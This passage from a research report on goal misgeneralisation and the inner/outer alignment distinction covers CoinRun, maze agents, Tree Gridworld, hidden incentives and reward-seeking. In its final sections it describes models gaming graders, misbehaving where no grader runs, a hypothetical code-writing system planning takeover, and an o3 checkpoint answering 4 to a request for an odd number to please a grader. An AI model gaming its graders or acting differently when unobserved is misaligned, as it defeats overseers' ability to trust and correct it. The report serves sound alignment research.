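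Brown and Young then built a model, called *latent policy gradients*, that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million network parameters with 10 numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes in the tests. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

Here φ marks the features the object has, w is the list of 10 numbers, and S is a table that controls how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. When the only alternative is to reach nothing, the predicted chance that the agent reaches the object is p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

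The model simulates each stage of training by adjusting w in small steps to increase

J = p + τh(p)

where h(p) is the entropy, which is highest when p is one half, and τ (here a number and not a path) controls how strongly the model favours uncertainty. The adjustments stop when v reaches 1/τ. The fitted value of τ was 0.698, so training stops when v is about 1.43 and the agent reaches its training object about 81 per cent of the time. The next stage starts from the values left by the previous one.

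A simplified example shows how the model reproduces the patterns. Suppose training continues until the object's value is 1, all features start at 0 and gain value equally fast, and they don't affect one another. Training on a red diamond gives 0.5 to red and 0.5 to diamond. A red cross is then already worth 0.5 because it is red, so the second stage has to add only another 0.5, which it splits equally. The results are:

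| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The first goal persists, the shared feature grows stronger, and the new feature gains only half as much as it would have without the first stage. The red diamond is now worth 1.25 and the red cross 1, so this simplified agent would prefer the object it trained on first to the one it trained on last. Brown and Young compare the model with theories of animal conditioning, in which a signal that already predicts a reward can block an animal from learning about a second signal.

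They measured the model's error with the KL divergence between the predicted and observed outcomes, which is zero for a perfect prediction. They also fitted one variant of the model that ignored the order of the stages and another that used only the last stage.

| Method | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents when fitted on single-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
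| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| Guessing all outcomes equally | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

When the researchers held out a quarter of the training histories, the error was 0.1532, so the model was not just memorising the agents it was fitted to. The second column is a harder test because the model had to predict the effects of a second stage without having seen any two-stage agents.

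Earlier training matters, since using only the last stage made the predictions much worse. The order of the stages matters less than it might seem from the individual examples, because ignoring it hardly increased the error across all agents. The predictions could still be improved, since fitting a separate score for every object directly to each agent's choices gave an error of 0.0921. However, that fit describes choices already observed and doesn't predict them from training.

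All of these agents used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, and each training history had only one random starting point. A different network might favour colour over shape. Brown and Young argue that the large number of related training histories partly makes up for the lack of repeated runs.

### Goals as summaries and goals as structures

The word "goal" can mean a summary of what an agent does or something inside the agent that produces its behaviour. Orseau and colleagues illustrate the first meaning with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which has a network that plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its play well. In this sense, a goal is a good description if it predicts behaviour more simply than the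 alternatives.

The fourth premise requires only this meaning of "goal". The runs through the permeable wall and the consistent choices between objects are evidence about goals in this sense. The latent policy gradients model is also such evidence, despite its name, because Brown and Young inferred its 10 numbers from the agents' behavior rather than from their networks.

The disadvantage is that two descriptions with the same predictions are equally good, even if different mechanisms would make the agent behave differently in a situation nobody has tested. Evidence from inside the network could help choose between them, and Mini and colleagues looked for it in the maze network. About halfway through the network, they found that the activity of 11 of 128 *channels* seemed to follow the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of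 the maze.

They tested the channels by replacing their activity with activity recorded in another maze. This changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. In another test, they raised a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 in that layer, and the mouse often, but not always, headed for the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect, so the network probably has other ways of tracking it.

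These interventions are stronger evidence of an internal cause than any amount of observation, because the researchers changed the network without changing the maze. But they do not show that the network stores a goal. The channels may only record where the cheese is, while the rest of the network determines whether to approach it. In another experiment that fits this reading, the researchers subtracted the difference in activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, and the mouse often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. None of this shows that the network searches through possible plans, as a mesa-optimiser would.

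The difference between what an agent detects and what it pursues also matters for CoinRun. An agent might run past the coin because it has learned to move right, or because it pursues coins but still expects to find one at the end of the level, and its moves could be the same in both cases. Neither failure would come from the coded reward, but in the second case the agent would have a false belief rather than a wrong goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* proposes judging an agent's behaviour against its internal beliefs as well as the actual state of the environment, which would help to separate the two explanations.

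## Whether the choice of training levels is part of the specification

According to the argument by elimination, the fault lies in what the agent learned and not in the reward. But what an agent learns also depends on its training levels, which the designers choose too. In CoinRun, they put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level. If that choice was part of the specification, then the specification was wrong even though the reward function was right, and CoinRun, the usual example of an inner failure, is an outer failure.

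### The objection from the rewards the agent received

Two teams could both want an agent to collect coins but write different reward functions. One rewards touching the coin, and the other rewards reaching the spot beside the end wall, where the coin lies in every training level. Both functions return the same number at every step of training, so if the teams use the same learning algorithm and random seed, they get identical networks. When the coin is moved, both agents run past it. Going by the reward code, the first team has an inner alignment failure and the second an outer one, even though their agents are identical.

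The objection to classifying failures by the reward code runs as follows:

1. A reward function affects an agent only through the rewards the agent receives in training.
2. In the training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same rewards.
3. The reward that the code would return for a displaced coin therefore had no effect on the agent.
4. Something that had no effect on the agent can't explain its misbehaviour, so it is a poor basis for classifying the failure.
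5. The agent learned from the reward and the levels together, and running to the end satisfies that combination.
6. The designers chose both, so they specified the wrong thing, and the failure is an outer one.

The point about cause and effect comes from a commenter on Shah's pull-request scenarios, who thought it made no sense to classify a failure by a reward that the agent never received. The conclusion that the failure is an outer one comes from John Wentworth's *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). For a system that stops learning before deployment, Wentworth takes outer alignment to mean that good performance in the training environment reliably indicates good performance in the deployment environment. Outer alignment therefore fails if any possible system could do well in training and badly in deployment.

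Wentworth's main example is evolution. Wanting birth control did not reduce anyone's number of children in the ancestral environment, because there were no birth control pills, but it does now. He calls this an outer failure, because reproductive success in the ancestral environment and reproductive success in the modern one are different objectives. Similarly, a virus that spreads well among the rodents of one island may spread badly on the mainland. A virus has no inner objective, so he concludes that failures of this kind don't depend on an agent having one.

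Wentworth then argues that an agent with unwanted behaviour falls into one of two cases. If it earned the highest possible reward in training, the training objective allowed the behaviour, and the failure is outer. If it earned less, the training algorithm failed to optimise fully. Inner failures can therefore come only from imperfect optimisation. The CoinRun agent plays its training levels almost perfectly, and a perfect player could run to the end every time on those levels, so his argument makes CoinRun an outer failure.

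### Four ways to draw the line

Researchers have defined the difference between outer and inner failures in at least four ways, and CoinRun's classification depends on the definition.

| Basis for the line | Question | Answer for CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Does the reward code score the misbehaviour highly in the test? | No, so the failure is inner |
| Training feedback | Was any of the reward in training wrong? | No, so the failure is inner |
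| Primary cause | Did wrong training rewards contribute more than inductive biases? | No, so the failure is inner |
| Reward plus training levels | Could an agent do well in training and still misbehave in the test? | Yes, so the failure is outer |

The objection applies directly only to the objectives row, the only one that uses the reward for a displaced coin. The training feedback and primary cause rows use rewards the agent received, and CoinRun is still an inner failure under them. So someone can accept that unseen rewards are irrelevant and still reject Wentworth's conclusion, which also requires treating the training levels as part of the specification, as *Alignment of Language Agents* does.

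Richard Ngo proposed the test of primary cause in *Outer vs inner misalignment* because he thought the test based on objectives would fail when the new environment is very different from the old one. He suggested measuring how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the misbehaviour. If correcting a few rewards would prevent it, the failure is clearly outer. In CoinRun there are no rewards to correct, since the coin is beside the wall in every training level and any reward for getting it is also a reward for reaching the wall.

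Ngo mentions speculative proposals to base rewards on a network's internal activity as well as its actions. Such a reward might favour networks that respond to the coin, and the CoinRun failure would then count as an outer one by his test. Ngo accepts that the line between inner and outer failures would move as methods improve. He thinks turning inner failures into outer ones would be useful progress, because outer failures are easier to see and correct.

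His test compares wrong rewards with inductive biases, and it counts everything else that affects how an agent generalises, including the training levels, as an inductive bias. But an inductive bias belongs to the network and its training algorithm, whereas the designers chose the position of the coin. If the levels counted as a separate cause, they would be a strong candidate for the primary cause in CoinRun.

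### Replies from those who keep the distinction

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Ngo objected that this definition makes almost every failure an outer one. Designers can't train an agent on every situation it will meet, so any problem that first appears in deployment would count as a failure of the specification. Another commenter gave a trivial example. Suppose the designers add a 0 to every input in training and a 1 to every input in deployment. Some possible agent behaves well when it sees the 0 and badly when it sees the 1, so outer alignment fails regardless of the reward.

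Wentworth answered that training and deployment can differ, as long as the training method handles the differences that matter. This requirement is reasonable, but it mostly concerns how the agent learns. If a designer had written the right reward and was told that outer alignment had failed, they would still have to look for the fault in the learning method or the levels.

Evan Hubinger defends a definition of outer alignment that concerns only the objective. In his exchange with Wentworth, he calls an objective outer aligned if every model that is optimal for it, given perfect optimisation and unlimited data, behaves well. The data is meant to include the situations that arise in deployment. CoinRun's reward meets this definition, because an agent that trained without limit on levels with displaced coins and earned the maximum reward would collect the coins.

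Wentworth replied that unlimited data can still contain the wrong proportions. A system that optimises an average will do badly in rare cases if that lets it do better in common ones, so its best policy depends on whether training situations make up 25 or 98 per cent of the data. Hubinger's answer for reinforcement learning was to judge the optimal policy in the environment the agent will actually encounter.

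After this exchange, Wentworth added a note to his post saying that he and the others had been using the terms differently. He restated his claim to say that a system will be aligned if its objective is right, it generalises without error and training optimises fully. In these terms, CoinRun has the right objective and a generalisation error, which is close to what Langosco and colleagues say about it. His remaining point is that an agent can generalise badly without an inner search process, and the 2022 definitions of goal misgeneralisation already allow for that. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, still uses the original version of his argument to illustrate why researchers classify failures inconsistently.

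#### Different repairs

Keeping the distinction helps designers decide what to change. One commenter on Wentworth's post gives the example of an agent that is meant to reach the exit of a maze, but is trained only in mazes with red exit doors. If the reward is for reaching red objects, it will train the wrong behaviour in mazes with blue doors, so the designers have to change the reward. If the reward is for reaching the exit, some agent that earns the maximum reward also does what the designers want, and they need to add mazes with doors of other colours to make training more likely to produce that agent.

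The same reasoning distinguishes the two imaginary CoinRun teams. Suppose both respond to the failure by moving the coins in their training levels and training again. The coin team's agent now gets no reward for running past a coin, so training favors fetching it. The wall team's agent still gets its full reward at the wall, so more training on these levels will only reinforce its habit of running there. The way each team's code handles a displaced coin determines what the second round of training reinforces, although it had no effect on the first.

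This reply is convincing about repairs, but it does not refute the objection's causal claim. The coin team's correct reward function does not explain why its agent ran to the end, since the wall team's function would have produced the same agent. The argument by elimination shows that the coin team has no reason to rewrite its reward, but it does not show that the team's choice of levels was blameless.

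The commenter who gave the exit-door example also admits an exception. When suitable training data is harder to find than another acceptable objective that is easier to learn, the practical way to fix an inner failure is to change the reward.

Others keep the terms but stop using them to label failures. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* quotes Paul Christiano as saying that one can't divide a system into outer alignment parts and inner alignment parts. He mostly uses the terms for a particular kind of strategy. *on the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* describes such a strategy in two parts. The first is to provide rewards that would lead to good outcomes if the AI maximised them as well as it can, and the second is to ensure that the AI actually tries to maximise them. Choosing training levels would fall mainly under the second part, which the CoinRun designers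 neglected after completing the first.

### The yellow gem and the red line

The reply about repairs depends on the assumption that the reward code determines what counts as success in the test. It does for a displaced coin, but not in the maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They gave an agent trained on yellow lines a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem).

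Neither the red line nor the yellow gem is a yellow line, so read literally, the code rewards neither, and the four classifications don't help much. The test based on objectives gives no result until the designers say what they wanted. If they say lines, the failure is inner under the tests based on training feedback and primary cause, because every reward in training was right, but outer under Wentworth's original definition. The repair doesn't settle the question either, because designers who wanted lines would add red lines and yellow gems to the training mazes and write code that rewards only the lines, which both changes the levels and completes the reward.

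#### What the agents had learned to detect

The description "prefers colour to shape" also turned out to be too simple. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the maze. They had found that shrinking the image to the size the agent receives made the line disappear about half of the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time, so some of the original preference for the gem might have come from not seeing the line. They redrew both objects to keep them visible, used pure colours and removed dead ends from the mazes.

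Most of the first 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and most stayed competent. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

The likely explanation is that the network receives each image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either grid. An agent that relies on the green grid will notice a green line but not a red one. With plain black backgrounds, about half the agents preferred a red line and the rest preferred a green one. This preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that much of the apparent preference for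 colour comes from an arbitrary choice of colour channel. Their finding may not hold outside these mazes; in the mazes that Brown and Young used, shape mattered more than colour.

The agents in each set of 100 had the same reward and the same kind of levels. They differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the particular levels it saw. In another set of 512 agents, trained to reach a white line, exactly one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The reward and the type of level were consistent with several goals, and which one an agent learned depended on chance. The choice of levels therefore explains why an agent could learn a wrong goal, but not why one agent learned it and another didn't.

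### What happens when designers change the levels

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents with the same reward but different proportions of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Moving the coin in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced how often agents missed it and ended at the wall, and moving it in more levels helped further. The original training levels already varied in layout, obstacles and enemies, but the coin was always at the end of the level.

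An agent that ignores the coin loses surprisingly little reward under these conditions. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent on ordinary levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got 59.13 per cent of the coins, although it didn't seem to look for them. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got 55.50 per cent. If an agent that ignores coins still gets 59 per cent of the displaced ones, it loses only about 0.02 × 0.41, or 0.8 per cent, of its reward when 2 per cent of the coins are moved, yet training still corrected most of the habit.

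Changing the training levels had less effect in the maze with the cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents became better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was.

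One possible reason is that heading for the corner still worked for most of the route. A mouse that heads for the upper right and looks around when it arrives will find the cheese in every training maze. An agent that always runs right, however, will miss some of the randomly placed coins. Adding variety therefore helps only if it makes the proxy fail. Sixteen different cheese positions near the corner may help less than a few levels with the cheese at the opposite end.

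#### A repair without new rewards

Armstrong and colleagues also tried to correct the CoinRun agent without giving it any reward for displaced coins. Their algorithm, ACE, compared images from the training levels with unlabelled images from 50 test levels. It produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person then looked at an example of success under each and picked the coin reward. After another 100,000 steps of training on that reward, the agent got 71.70 per cent of displaced coins. A version that used the average of the two rewards, with no human choice, got 65.42 per cent.

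This result supports the claim that the original training did not determine the goal, since a single choice between two pictures supplied much of the missing information. It also shows why a coded reward is useful, because the function that checks for contact with the coin could have made the same choice without a person. But the evidence is limited, because ACE is proprietary and the researchers, two of whom worked for the company Aligned AI, tested it on only one game.

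### When rare levels are too rare

Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize the question of how much variety is enough. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, so a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses no intended return there. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible intended return by more than C.

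Let α be the proportion of distinguishing levels in training and β the larger proportion in deployment. CoinRun with the coin always at the end has an α of 0. Real training also stops short of perfection, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues count a policy as good enough if its average return is within some small amount ε of the maximum. With V(π) for the average return of a policy π on the training levels, the condition is

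V(π) ≥ max V − ε

Theorem 1 concerns ordinary training, which optimises for this average. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, some policy meets the condition but pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, where its intended return is more than βC below the best.

Suppose that 1 per cent of training levels distinguish the goals. A policy pursuing the proxy earns 0 on those levels and 1 on the rest, for an average of 0.99. If training stops once the agent's average reward is within 0.02 of the maximum, this policy passes, but it earns nothing in a deployment environment with only distinguishing levels. If 5 per cent of the training levels were distinguishing, its average would be 0.95 and it would fail the same test.

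The theorem shows only that training can produce such a policy. Many other policies also score at least 0.98, including some that pursue the intended goal, and the theorem doesn't establish which of them a real algorithm favours. In CoinRun, for example, training corrected a habit that probably reduced the reward by less than 1 per cent.

The example also raises a problem for Wentworth's argument. If no training levels have displaced coins, the agent that runs to the end can earn the maximum reward, so its failure counts as outer. If 1 per cent of levels have them, the same agent earns slightly less than the maximum, and its failure counts as imperfect optimisation. Yet the agent behaves the same way in both cases, and the designers have made nearly the same mistake. Wentworth could keep the classification from changing by counting a reward of 0.99 as good performance, but then the line between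 outer and inner failures would depend on how large a shortfall he tolerates.

#### The proportions in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three gridworlds to see where ordinary training fails: cheese in the corner of a maze, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. They varied the proportion of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 per cent to 10 per cent and tested each agent only on distinguishing levels. With cheese in the corner and with keys and chests, ordinary training led to goal misgeneralisation until about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. With cheese on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent it.

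Together with the 2 per cent in CoinRun, these thresholds show that no single proportion is safe. Designers can't assume that adding a few unusual levels to a training set solves the problem, and they may not know which proxy those levels should break.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Theorem 2 describes a way to avoid depending on the original proportions. Training can use the *minimax expected regret* objective, which minimises the agent's regret on the worst possible mix of levels rather than maximising its average return on a fixed mix. Regret is the gap between the policy's return and the highest return it could have achieved, and an imaginary adversary picks the levels where the current policy's gap is largest.

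In the example, the adversary would pick only distinguishing levels. The proxy policy has a regret of 1 on each of them, so it no longer comes within 0.02 of the optimum. Any policy that comes within 0.02 against this adversary is also within 0.02 of the best possible return on every mix of levels, including the mix it meets in deployment. The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the whole level, although Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a modified version for agents that can't. The guarantee covers only the kinds of level that the adversary can choose, so it does not extend to levels with displaced coins if nobody built them into the simulator.

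This weakens the original objection. The code's scoring of levels with a displaced coin had no influence on the CoinRun agent because no such levels appeared in training. The adversary searches for levels where the agent's behavior differs from what the code rewards and adds them to training. A programmatic reward makes this practical because the code can score any number of new levels without a human rater.

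#### How the methods work

Real training can't search every mix of levels, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximations:

- *Robust prioritised level replay* keeps a store of levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high. It alternates between sampling new levels to see whether they belong in the store and training the agent on levels already there.
- *ACCEL* does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored levels, which gives it more levels similar to those that caused trouble.

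Both need to know the highest return possible on a level. The researchers compared an exact calculation, which an ordinary training run would not have, with an estimate based on the highest return the agent had achieved there.

In most cases the methods selected distinguishing levels much more often than chance, and so prevented goal misgeneralisation where ordinary training failed. In the cheese-in-the-corner environment, all of them prevented it when 1 per cent of the levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10 per cent. ACCEL with the exact calculation prevented it in all three environments at every nonzero proportion the researchers tried, down to 1 level in 100,000.

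#### Where they fail

The less advanced versions failed when distinguishing levels became too rare. Level replay can only repeat levels it has sampled, so it can't help if it never samples a distinguishing one. The main version of ACCEL had the same limit, because its edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could do this, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation even with no distinguishing levels in the original mix. Designers still have to create edits that can move the cheese, so they choose which levels are possible.

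In keys and chests, ACCEL with the estimated maximum did worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels have few chests, and an agent is unlikely to earn a high return on them by luck. Suppose the best possible return on a level is 0.9, but the agent has never earned more than 0.2 and now averages 0.2. Its true regret is 0.7, but the estimate is 0, so the method has no basis for keeping the level. ACCEL's greater freedom to alter levels seems to have hurt performance by giving it more ways to follow a bad estimate.

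All of these methods also assume that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, since designers can easily get rare cases wrong. For the agent trained on yellow lines, the adversary would have no correct score to use until the designers had decided whether to reward the line or the gem. If their function rewarded the wrong one, the adversary would search for mazes containing both and train the agent on the mistake.

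## Agents that can observe, influence or pursue the reward itself

In the experiments described so far, training ends before the test begins, and the agent's actions affect its reward only within the current episode. Other systems keep learning while in use, and their own behaviour can change the situations they learn from. Some training methods let an agent's current actions increase its reward in later episodes. A capable agent may also realise that its actions are being scored and start to pursue the score itself. All these cases make the argument by elimination harder to apply, even if the reward code contains no mistakes.

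### An agent that changes its own situation

In Tree Gridworld, which Shah and colleagues built alongside Monster Gridworld, the agent causes the change that exposes its wrong goal. It earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are standing and very slowly when none are. The agent learns continually, with no resets and no separate test. The best policy is to chop sustainably, taking fewer trees when they are scarce.

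At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so the grid usually held 10 trees. As it became more skilful, its reward rose and the trees thinned out. It kept chopping when only one to three trees remained, and most of its 256 copies of the environment lost all their trees. A long period of almost no reward followed. The agent then learned to stop seeking out the last few trees, and the trees and the reward recovered. By the end it rarely sought out trees until about seven were standing. In other runs, where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent still wiped them out and could never recover.

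Shah and colleagues classify the deforestation as goal misgeneralisation. Until its reward peaked, the agent was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Its experience was therefore consistent with both the intended goal of chopping sustainably and the goal of chopping as fast as possible.

This reading requires a division between training and test, which the experiment lacks. Shah and colleagues add one by treating everything the agent has experienced up to a given moment as its training data. Rohin Shah recommended the same approach to a commenter who asked how to classify a catastrophe that happens during training. He would place the division at the moment the system begins to carry out its plan. Inputs the system had already learned from by then would count as training data, and later inputs as test data.

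The diagnosis then depends on which moment a researcher treats as the end of training. If it is the peak of the reward, training seems to have succeeded, and the deforestation is a failure in new situations. If it is the middle of the deforestation, the agent is earning almost nothing, which looks like unfinished training. If it is near the end of the run, there is no failure to explain. The peak is a sensible choice, but a researcher can identify it only after seeing what came next.

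The commenter also pointed out that the later inputs might be identical to earlier ones, and that "bad generalisation" would then be an odd description. Shah agreed that the name would be misleading in that case, but did not expect it to happen.

Continual learning weakens one objection to counterfactual rewards. The reward for a displaced coin never affected the CoinRun agent, but in Tree Gridworld the reward for a bare grid began to affect the agent as soon as it had cleared the grid. This correction came too late to save the trees, and it was useless where they could not grow back.

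Whether the reward was right depends on the objective's time horizon. If future rewards were discounted heavily enough, the best policy would be to chop the last tree immediately, and the deforestation would be an outer alignment failure.

### Rewards that carry over between episodes

Resetting the environment between episodes is supposed to stop an agent from profiting later from what it does now. Evan Hubinger's 2019 list of experiments includes one that would deliberately add a *side-channel*, an action that raises the agent's reward only in the next episode. Researchers would measure whether the agent uses it and whether that depends on the training method. Hubinger wanted to know this because some proposals for safe training rely on agents that care only about the current episode.

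A commenter doubted that using the side-channel would be an inner failure, because the learning scheme might have selected for it. For example, a scheme could replace the agent's network with a random one whenever the agent fails an episode, and otherwise leave it unchanged. If half of all random networks succeed in 90 per cent of episodes, while the other half also prepare for the next episode and succeed in 99 per cent, the first kind last 10 episodes on average and the second kind last 100. Over a long run, about 91 per cent of episodes would involve a network that prepares for the next episode, although the scheme never rewarded preparation.

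Hubinger agreed that this could be seen as more of an outer alignment problem, and considered it an important safety concern either way. The commenter later added that the argument does not hold for every learning algorithm, and that gradient descent might be an exception.

#### Two small tests

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested how much the choice of algorithm affects whether a learner follows an incentive. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. It is *hidden* from a learner that would not pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Otherwise, it is *revealed*. They built two very simple environments so that a learner's failure to follow an incentive could not be due to a lack of skill.

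In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. Predicting 0.5 instead of 0 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes later errors smaller. The designers want honest predictions, so a learner that does this fails the test.

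The other environment is a prisoner's dilemma that the agent plays against its own previous action. It pays as follows:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. Because the discount factor is zero, the agent should maximize only its current reward, which means defecting. It fails if it mostly cooperates. Cooperation here represents any attempt by the agent to improve its future situation, which the designers wanted to rule out.

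Ordinary learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations the learners often failed, even though the reward and the error measure had not changed. The method ranks learners by their performance on the last step before each replacement. A learner that has been cooperating benefits from this on that last step, so it tends to be copied.

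Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, can fail even without a population. In three of five runs, it settled into cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. If the agent's previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −1/2. But the agent usually repeats its previous action, so defection mostly earns −1/2 and cooperation mostly earns 0, which can bring the two estimates close together.

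Krueger and colleagues reduced these failures by rotating the learners through copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's investment goes to another. Rotation reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level of ordinary learners in most settings of the two tests. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed the users' interests faster, and rotation did not work well there.

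The score test from the boat race and CoinRun suggests an outer failure in the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step while the intended behaviour earns −1/2. Yet other learners behaved as intended on the same reward, and the simplest fix is to change the algorithm. Krueger and colleagues treat this as a specification problem because the designers stated the end they wanted but not the permitted means, and they count the choice of algorithm as part of the specification. An experimenter who wants to rule out an outer failure therefore has to check what the whole training procedure selects for, including any step that picks the best of several agents.

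### Why a coded reward cannot expose a reward-seeker

An agent may also receive its reward as an observation. Hubinger proposed training an agent this way and then altering the displayed reward during testing. An agent that followed the altered reward would have learned to look up its goal in the environment, while one that kept behaving as before would have learned a goal of its own. The sphere-visiting agent could also see its past rewards, but it kept following a bad guide even as it accumulated penalties.

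Language models can know much more about how they are graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader may be a reward function in training, a scoring program in an evaluation or a monitor in deployment. A model can earn high reward without being a reward-seeker. The CoinRun agent, for example, earned nearly all the reward available in training, but nothing suggests that it had any notion of being graded.

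A CoinRun agent that pursued reward itself, and had learned how the code awards it, would go to the coin wherever the researchers moved it, because reaching the coin earns the 10 points. Adding unusual levels to its training would change nothing. A search for levels where the agent has high regret would find none, since the agent does as well as possible wherever the reward code runs. The agent would pass every test in this report so far, and the experimenters would conclude that it had learned to collect coins.

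Its behaviour would differ only where no grader was running, or where the model was wrong about what the grader rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, says a model might misbehave where no grader is running even if its grader had been perfect.

Reward-seeking can produce either outer or inner alignment failures. A reward-seeker that cheats a flawed set of programming tests is doing what the code rewards, so the failure is outer. The failure is inner if the grader is sound and the agent misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is checking, because the code would score that behaviour badly.

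Højmark and colleagues' definition includes models that value reward for itself and models that seek it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. The pull-request system that wrote useful code while planning a takeover would belong to the second group. The definition does not separate the two kinds because they behave alike while a grader is present.

### Turner's objection

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that trained agents generally do not pursue reward, and that it is a mistake to think of reward as specifying a goal. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

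Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which were probably about rubbish and bins. Even if the robot later learns that the button changes its behaviour, it would have no reason to seize the button, because no thought about pressing it has ever been reinforced.

Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that seek it, because training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training equally favours reaching the goal, reaching red objects and seeking reward. He adds that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes without making that their aim.

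If Turner is right, an agent's failure to pursue reward is not a sign that anything went wrong. The argument by elimination still holds, but it should be stated differently. The CoinRun designers wanted an agent that collects coins. An agent that did so everywhere would be a complete success even if it cared nothing for reward, and one that collected coins only for the reward would have the wrong goal. The test is therefore whether the agent pursues what the reward code measures, which is coin collection.

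Turner also rejects the search for objectives that would be safe to maximise, and would replace the distinction between outer and inner alignment with the single question of how to develop good cognition in an agent. His argument about reward does not require going this far, because designers still need to know whether rewriting the reward would help, regardless of how reward affects the agent.

#### Replies

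In the comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano expected gradient descent to favour reward-seeking in systems that understand the world well. He thought a policy of choosing whatever will lead to reward tends to earn more than one of trying to complete the task, and that the two would earn the same only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition".

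Steve Byrnes was less sure, because early in training reward and task completion may go together so closely that the agent comes to like the task, the reward or both. Other features of training could also outweigh a small difference in reward. Turner's view seemed plausible to Lukas Finnveden if reward and task completion differ only when an agent seizes control of its reward, but less plausible if there are always small differences to exploit, as when an agent can usually get slightly more reward by working out what will please a human rater.

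When a coded reward matches the task exactly, as in CoinRun, a reward-seeking agent earns no more than one that pursues the task itself, so training does not favor it on that basis. Reward-seekers do have an advantage when flawed tests are used to grade a model's programs. They also have one when a model is trained on many tasks with different graders, because working out what the grader rewards is useful in every task.

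In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to *model-free policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly and do not plan with a learned model of the world. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), the writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. Turner has since argued that the cheating seen in current language models is not evidence against his view, because a model that writes in the expected answers to a test has found an unintended solution and need not be pursuing reward for its own sake.

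### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Whether a particular model seeks reward is partly an empirical question, and sometimes its stated reasoning seems to show the answer. Højmark and colleagues describe a checkpoint saved late in the training of OpenAI's o3 that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

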